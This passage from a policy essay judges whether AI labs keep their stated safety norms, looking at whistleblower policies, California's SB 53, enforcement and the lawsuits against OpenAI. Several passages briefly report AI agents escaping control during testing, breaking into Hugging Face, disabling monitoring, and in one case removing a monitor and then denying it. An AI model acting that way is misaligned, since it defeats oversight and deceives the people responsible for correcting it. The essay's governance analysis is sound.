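| Did the company pay a price for the norm? | An insincere company would probably have acted differently | A rich company paying to look good |
| Did it keep the norm when unobserved? | Staff follow the norm in their daily work | Breaches that nobody has leaked |
| Did it keep the norm after circumstances changed? | The company had reasons beyond convenience | A bigger temptation later |
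| Can someone inside enforce it? | The norm could survive a conflict with management | A power that nobody dares to use |
| Does the company say the same to every audience? | Its public position is its real one | A consistent request for weak rules |

### What the norm cost

The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people can't credibly reveal their private intentions when others know they have a reason to mislead. The usual solution is to look for costly signals. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for the Georgetown think tank CSET. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down or fails to deliver. The four kinds they describe differ mainly in when the sender incurs the cost.

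| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Promising to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Submitting to continuing verification |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover some of the money | Investing in models that people can interpret |

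A costly action is evidence of sincerity only if it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million to a lab, and giving outside evaluators full access costs $20 million in staff time (these numbers are invented). A lab that follows its rules gains $80 million by letting the evaluators in. A lab that breaks its rules would lose another $200 million when they reported it, so it would end up $120 million worse off and would keep them out. Publishing a safety framework might cost either lab $1 million, so both would publish one, which makes a framework's existence weak evidence that a company is sincere.

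The example assumes that the evaluators can see and report everything, which isn't yet true. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, but it excluded some information, including the design of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share (Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report). Both companies have real secrets to protect, but a lab takes less risk by admitting evaluators when it has more control over what they see and publish.

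A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it harms the company. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and that November it raised a record sum from investors, so the withdrawal can't have hurt it much with them.

### What staff see, and whether they can say it

Employees are the best witnesses to what a company does when outsiders aren't watching. Before 2024, outsiders could learn little from the silence of former OpenAI employees, because the company had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although nearly $2 million of his vested shares was at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

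In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's other agreements. They said these could penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from talking to regulators. It published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, and the timing led Transformer to question how much of the policy was public relations (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*). In its favour, OpenAI had opened an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, before the scandal broke.

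Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It publicly renounced them in July 2024, about two months after OpenAI's came to light.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). They asked for an end to agreements that stop staff from criticising a company over risk, and for anonymous ways to reach boards, regulators and independent experts. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them much, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and most of the dangers they feared weren't illegal.

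Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is still only partial. California's SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic risks, but late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A federal whistleblower bill introduced in May 2025 was still pending in November 2026 (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

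Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. It obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces $50,000 in fines for each breach. Meta argues that she broke the agreement she signed when she left. *Hawley Investigates Meta's Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into her treatment in July 2026. Although the book isn't about frontier models, an AI researcher at Meta who follows the case has good reason to expect that criticising the company would be expensive, whatever its policies promise.

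In the most famous departure of 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The article's headline refers to three years "at the lab", but Coxon split those years between the two companies and spent only four months at Anthropic. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

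Giving up the shares is evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. His testimony about Anthropic's conduct is also milder than his posts suggest. He said in an interview that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules, but he feared that it would cut corners as the pressure grew, and he doubted that any company's rules would hold.

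*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's reply is in some ways more informative than the resignation, because he knows the company's alignment work well and still worked there.

A witness's access matters more than how alarmed they sound. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the start of October, had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that the labs were not being careful enough and that new rules would not fix this without a change of culture. Mrinank Sharma, who ran safeguards research at Anthropic and left in February, had written that it was hard to make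 sure an organisation's principles guided its actions (WSFL's *AI safety shake-up*). Sharma had watched for this from the inside and came close to describing decoupling, but did not identify a particular broken rule.

Former employees who speak publicly are also a selected sample. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are alarmed and the rest are content. A tenth of each group leaves in a year, including 10 of the alarmed employees. If half of those 10 speak publicly and none of the other leavers do, outsiders hear from five people, all of them alarmed, although 90% of the staff are content. Under a strict non-disparagement agreement, outsiders might hear from nobody, even though the staff's opinions would be the same.

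An anonymous survey would avoid much of this problem. The Future of Life Institute considers it good practice for a lab to publish one in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it reports no such survey from any of the nine companies it grades. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a campaign group, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their company's policy (AIWI), but its claim can't replace the companies' own figures.

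### When keeping the norm becomes harder

A company may keep a rule only because it is convenient, so restraint that hurts its business is better evidence that it holds the norm. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and held back its release while using it for safety research. *Decoding Intentions* treats the delay as a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up the chance to reach the market before ChatGPT. In March 2024, however, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' best models. People still dispute whether the company had ever promised to stay behind the frontier. The delay may well have been sincere, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do two years later.

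Anthropic did better when the Pentagon demanded that it drop its two limits on military use, because it kept them after the consequences of doing so had become much more serious. Such cases are rare, and outsiders can't arrange them. A company can also fail this test for a good reason, such as learning that a rule doesn't work. It helps to ask whether the evidence the company gives for a change would have persuaded it if the change had been bad for business.

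### Who can say no

A norm is safer if someone can enforce it against the chief executive. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the risks of new models and recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. OpenAI can answer that somebody has to make the final decision and that the board can reverse that decision. The institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement.

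Formal powers can also fail in use, because a veto works only if the people who hold it could keep their positions after using it. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023 when it fired Altman, but he was back within days because most of the staff threatened to leave.

The chemical industry's experience shows what can happen when nobody has such a power. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's main trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 the association required every member to commit to principles and codes of practice on pollution, accidents and dealings with local communities. Members assessed their own progress, and in its early years the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

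King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They took the toxic emissions that American plants had to report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant's total with what would be expected for its size and type. They followed members and non-members from before the programme to the mid-1990s. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has great difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, since poor performers can join for the reputation and change little.

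The comparison has limits. If non-members copied the codes, the study would have missed that benefit. There are also far fewer AI labs than chemical companies, so they can watch one another more easily. But the Seoul pledge has the same design, and several signatories didn't keep it. King and Lenox could reach a firm conclusion only because the law already required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined. Nobody has comparable data on how often labs skip a test or switch off a monitor.

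### The same message to every audience

InfluenceMap, a London think tank, has spent about a decade comparing what companies say about climate change with how they lobby. It breaks climate policy into questions, such as carbon taxes and emissions standards, and sets a benchmark for each, based mainly on the findings of the UN's climate panel. Its analysts collect evidence from a fixed list of sources, including corporate websites, consultation responses, executives' statements and press reports. They score each item from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support and combine the results into a score out of 100. They rate the company's trade groups separately, include those ratings in the company's final grade, and measure how actively it lobbies. In 2023, InfluenceMap compared nearly 300 large companies' lobbying with their climate pledges and judged that 58% were at risk of "net zero greenwash".

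A simplified version for AI shows why the range of sources matters. Suppose a lab's chief executive publishes an essay supporting mandatory outside testing (+2), its lobbyists ask a legislature to weaken a testing bill (−1), and its trade group campaigns to defeat the bill (−2). The average is −1/3, or about 42 out of 100, whereas the essay alone would score 100.

An AI version would need a benchmark, and there is no obvious one. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence on AI's risks but deliberately recommends no policies. Analysts could instead use each company's own framework, which would measure consistency but would reward a lab for promising little. They would also need dated copies of letters and draft bills, which companies can keep private. For example, readers of Anthropic's public framework could not have guessed one term of its leaked draft bill. Wiblin points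 out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that, under the bill, any order to stop a model would have expired after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.

### Whistleblower protection at OpenAI and Anthropic

Whistleblower protection is a good norm for trying all five tests because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their policies. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only leading lab whose full policy was public, according to a Future of Life Institute survey. Anthropic has since published its own, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no more than parts of theirs.

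The institute's 2026 index scores the policies on 29 points drawn largely from international standards, with a zero wherever the institute found no information. On a scale from 0 to 10, Anthropic gets 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0, and the other four get 0.5 or less. The gaps among the top three mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for letting investigators communicate with anonymous reporters, but OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes such a system. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6.

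The two policies have different weaknesses. Anthropic's covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not published, as AIWI points out. OpenAI's is broader but treats safety worries less formally than misconduct. OpenAI investigates reports of fraud and aims to reply within two business days. When an employee reports a weak safeguard, the compliance team instead reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. However, an intentional breach of its AI safety policies does count as misconduct.

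OpenAI also promises that staff may go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. It makes no similar promise about talking to outside safety researchers, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. That difference became important in early October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

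Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access because of earlier work. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). OpenAI also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs, and that some of them had used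 disappearing messages with the outside researcher.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lab can legitimately fire someone for leaking the design of its models, and Anthropic forbids its staff to share the same kind of information with METR. Disappearing messages look bad, though many people use them routinely. But if OpenAI won't even tell the people it fired what they disclosed, their former colleagues can't know which conversations with evaluators are safe, and cautious employees will talk to evaluators less.

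| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024 under public pressure | Renounced its terms in 2024 after OpenAI's became public; a senior researcher publicly agreed with Coxon before the share sale |
| Unobserved | Failed before 2024; no figures on reports since | Failed before 2024; no figures on reports since |
| Changed circumstances | Expanded its policy in January 2026; fired three safety researchers in October for disputed reasons | No publicly known retaliation from mid-2025 to June 2026 |
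| Power to enforce | Compliance staff can take a concern to a board committee; no right of appeal | No separate channel for complaints about executives; no right of appeal |
| Every audience | Wants protection in federal law, but left it off its list for the states | Sought narrower protection in SB 1047; endorsed SB 53, which includes protection |

Anthropic does somewhat better, mainly because it has no equivalent of the October firings. It also appears to have left Hubinger alone after such an embarrassing admission, which would be modest evidence that its staff can speak openly. But it had a self-interested reason to do so, because losing a well-known safety researcher just before selling shares would also have been embarrassing. Neither company has shown that it holds the norm, and both secretly restricted former staff until the restrictions became public.

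The missing evidence wouldn't be hard to produce. Microsoft, Siemens and Volkswagen publish yearly statistics on internal reports, and either lab could do the same, adding how many reports concerned safety and what happened to the people who made them. If the three researchers agreed, OpenAI could also let an independent reviewer examine its evidence against them and publish the conclusion without revealing confidential information.

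## Can law tie what companies do to what they say?

Outsiders mostly have to rely on the evidence companies choose to give them. A law can require companies to provide more evidence and penalise them for breaking rules they wrote for themselves. California's SB 53 has done both since January 1, 2026, but when the state sued OpenAI that November, it relied on older laws.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

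SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors, security and internal use. The law doesn't say what the approach should be, but a company that fails to follow its published framework violates the law, even if nobody is harmed.

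| Duty under SB 53 | Deadline | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the published framework | At all times | The company writes the framework and can change it |
| Publish and justify a material change | Within 30 days | The law doesn't define "material modification" |
| Summarise risk assessments of a new model | By its release | The company may redact trade secrets and security details |
| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | Few incidents qualify unless someone dies or is injured |
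| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | At all times | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define a material modification. The 30 days also start when the company makes the change, so a weaker rule can take effect before anyone outside the company knows about it.

Only the attorney general can sue for these violations, and the penalty is at most $1 million each, depending on severity. In May 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every eleven minutes. Amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California Assembly analysis. Another set of amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a separate California Legislature analysis. A company probably has more to fear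 from customers and investors learning that it broke its own safety rules than from the fine.

Staff who assess or manage severe risks can themselves sue over retaliation. Once they show that their report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have done the same without the report. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not conversations with outside evaluators such as METR, which are the subject of the dispute over OpenAI's October firings.

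The amendments also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause harm. An event like the Hugging Face break-in might have qualified under the earlier wording. An incident is still reportable without harm if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That could arguably cover the Astra agent that removed a monitor in October 2026 and then denied it. But OpenAI makes the first judgement about the risk, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily find out whether it filed one.

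### Deadlines, audits and the EU's code

New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Deadlines are easier to check than most safety promises, although a company can dispute when it discovered an incident. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 10 to 40 days after finding it. Its report would have missed a 72-hour deadline, and possibly a 15-day one, if laws with those deadlines had covered the breach.

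California can also accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would violate SB 53. This option is much narrower than the exemption OpenAI sought in August 2025, which would have let a company qualify by signing the EU code.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. An audit's reliability depends on the auditor, and OpenAI endorsed several California bills in September 2026, including AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors, and SB 813, which concerns organisations that assess AI risks. Such bills can improve the checking, but the company still writes most of the promises that auditors check.

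Zhu explains that signatories to the EU's code of practice must also reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and attach a changelog to each update saying how and why the framework changed. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. OpenAI describes its published Frontier Governance Framework as a summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, so regulators could hold the company to details that the public can't read.

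### The first allegations under SB 53

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes what could become the first test of that law, SB 53. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards.

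OpenAI said that it complied with the law but that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

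OpenAI gave its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. A rule doesn't much constrain a company that can settle an ambiguity in its own favour when the rule applies. OpenAI also wrote in the report's introduction that the classification meant "activating the associated safeguards", which most readers would take to mean all of them.

But OpenAI also wrote that it had applied the label as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level. If a cautious classification exposes a company to penalties that it could have avoided by waiting for proof, other companies will have a reason to wait.

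The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Safety experts raised the same issue in July after the Hugging Face break-in, and Fortune (2026) reported that some doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

The Midas Project made further allegations in September. By then, OpenAI had designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as its official framework under SB 53. The framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and covers manipulation without tiers. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune report, the group found no such tiers in the safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra.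 OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, and it rejected the group's reading of the law.

The missing tiers alone don't prove much, because OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and didn't promise to publish one for every model. The charge about loss of control is harder to answer. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of such assessments by the time it releases a model. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control. Unless OpenAI reported the assessment under another heading, it either left out a required summary or didn't do the assessment its framework describes.

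### What the states are suing over

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, neither brought directly under SB 53. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance.

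The competition claim rests partly on a gap between statements and conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI could have faced it without making any public statements about safety.

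Bonta's office could use subpoenas to demand information that journalists and watchdogs can't. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. These were OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

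OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major lab had identified. It pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. OpenAI has a point about being singled out, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But other labs' failures don't show whether OpenAI's assurances were true, and no court has ruled on that yet.

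The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum for one breach of SB 53. The court could count many more, such as by counting each misleading statement separately. The state's more serious requests are for an order to stop the conduct and for OpenAI to give up any profits from it. SB 53's penalty clause offers neither, which may help explain why Bonta used the older laws.

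Florida had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, before the break-in. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's office accused the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings while it marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The deception and misrepresentation claims concern whether OpenAI's statements matched what it knew, while the negligence claim concerns its conduct. Florida later sought a temporary order to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

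The Florida Attorney General's office says in its complaint that it has "personal knowledge" of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else on "information and belief". Lawyers use this wording routinely, but it also shows why a lab's consistency is hard to test. Proving what a lab did usually takes a subpoena or a witness, even though anyone can find what it promised.

At least eight states have sued over harm from ChatGPT itself, including harm to children and people in crisis. They allege that the chatbot pretends to be compassionate, which is more about how OpenAI presents its product than about its safety framework. State attorneys general (2026) came closer to frontier safety when they wrote to OpenAI about Hugging Face in August. They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and quoted reports that monitoring had been disconnected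 in earlier tests.

California drew on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October admission that agents had disabled monitoring. If voluntary disclosures supply the evidence for a lawsuit, labs have a reason to disclose only what the law requires. Legislators could offset this by reducing penalties for companies that report a failure promptly. SB 53's penalty provision ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation and doesn't mention disclosure.

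### Promises to investors and to regulators

Securities law also applies to the safety claims of companies that sell shares. In the US, a company may not mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. People who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and OpenAI has been preparing to go public, so shareholders could sue over claims about how these companies test or control their models.

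The sums could be far larger than under SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million for a violation. If a false safety claim cost the buyers in Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering 1% of what they had paid, they would lose $813 million.

Securities law compensates investors, not the public. If a lab skips a promised test, reaches the market sooner and makes more money, its shareholders may have no loss to sue over unless something goes wrong. Specific claims are also much riskier for a company than general statements such as "we take safety seriously", which courts tend to dismiss because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

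Regulators can also get promises from a single company. When OpenAI restructured, it made agreements meant to give its nonprofit parent independent oversight of the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees the Hugging Face break-in as a warning sign that the nonprofit may not be exercising enough oversight. An agreement like this can be more precise than a general law, but outsiders still need to know when and why the nonprofit used its powers.

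### Why enforceable promises reward vague ones

Suppose two labs both intend to test a model every month, but each misses two months in a year. One had promised monthly tests and the other "regular" tests. Under SB 53, the first lab has broken its framework twice and could owe up to $2 million, while the second has arguably broken nothing. A lab that tells the public more about its plans therefore risks a larger penalty for the same conduct.

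The promises in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework vary in how easily a regulator could check them. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which doesn't commit it to consulting anyone. But it also says it will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and a regulator could check whether it keeps to that schedule.

A legislature can reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements, such as audits or a fixed reporting deadline, but fixed requirements may quickly become outdated. SB 53 avoids that risk by letting companies decide the content, which also gives them more room to be vague.

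### One framework for the law and another for the company

Companies also limit their legal exposure by writing one document for their own safety policy and another for what the law requires. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties since December 19, 2025. OpenAI separated its documents in May 2026 and says its Preparedness Framework uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk and doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds.

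There is a good case for this separation. A company can use its voluntary policy to try out an ambitious rule without risking a penalty if the rule proves unworkable. If every sentence were enforceable, lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones first. Regulators also get a document organised around what the law requires, and don't have to extract the binding parts from a statement of the company's philosophy.

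However, the separation lets a company choose which of its promises are enforceable under SB 53. The Midas Project's February complaint concerned the Preparedness Framework, and it would be harder to bring now because OpenAI has named the other document as its official framework. The duty to justify changes within 30 days also does not apply to a document outside that framework. The ban on misleading statements still covers anything a company says about managing catastrophic risk, so a false claim about a voluntary policy could break the law, but failing to carry out a stated intention might not.

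Anthropic's record suggests that its binding compliance framework follows its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. On July 8, 2026, Anthropic changed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Sixteen days later, it revised the corresponding threshold in the framework "to align with" that change. The revision kept the two documents consistent, but the binding framework did not prevent Anthropic from changing the threshold.

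The separation also makes commitments harder to track. Zhu found that when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it moved its security-audit commitments into the compliance framework but never connected them to that document when explaining the rewrite. Someone who read only the policy would think Anthropic had dropped them. Companies could easily fix this by stating whether each commitment is legally binding and, if it has moved, where to find it.

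### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework, but not to list what it changed. Anthropic includes a changelog in its compliance framework, though the law doesn't require one. In the entry for March 2, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", but not whether any tier became stricter or looser. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts them, so readers couldn't compare the texts themselves.

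Zhu proposes that companies should have to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens it, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this duty. Early evidence suggests that a duty to justify changes isn't enough. In the revisions Zhu traced, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards. These figures give no sign of improvement, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse.

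The proposal would take companies very little effort, since they already have both versions and any word processor can mark the differences. But a company could comply in form only, by publishing a redline that hides one important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits. A redline also doesn't show whether a commitment became stronger or weaker, so a short list of the weakened commitments would be more useful to most readers. Someone would still have to decide what counts as material, though a regulator could adapt the test Zhu used.

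A duty to list changes would make any weakening of a company's rules easy to spot once the company published it, but wouldn't prevent it. Under SB 53, the company could still publish a change 30 days after making it. Customers, staff and legislators would find out sooner if the law required publication by the day a change took effect. The duty would work better if companies also had to keep every old version online and if it covered their voluntary policies, which contain many of the stricter promises.

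### Disclosing what companies ask for

Neither SB 53 nor the list Zhu proposes would reveal what a company asks for in private. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on but not what it wanted. A stronger law could require companies to say whether they support, oppose or want to amend a bill, and to publish any letters and draft text they give to legislators.

The text a company proposes matters more than the label it gives its position, because "support if amended" can describe a request to fix a typo or to remove the bill's main requirement. Anthropic's spokesperson said its draft federal bill represented the proposals in its public framework, but this was wrong on preemption. If the law had required Anthropic to publish the draft soon after first showing it to lawmakers, readers could have compared it with the framework without waiting for a leak.

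Lobbyists could respond by putting less in writing, and companies could still have a trade group make requests they would rather not make themselves. Requiring each member that lobbies on a bill to state whether it agrees with the group's position could partly address the trade-group problem. Private discussions also have some value, because companies and legislators need room to explore a compromise before defending it in public. A short delay in publication, until a committee first considers the bill, would preserve some of that room and still give the public time to respond.
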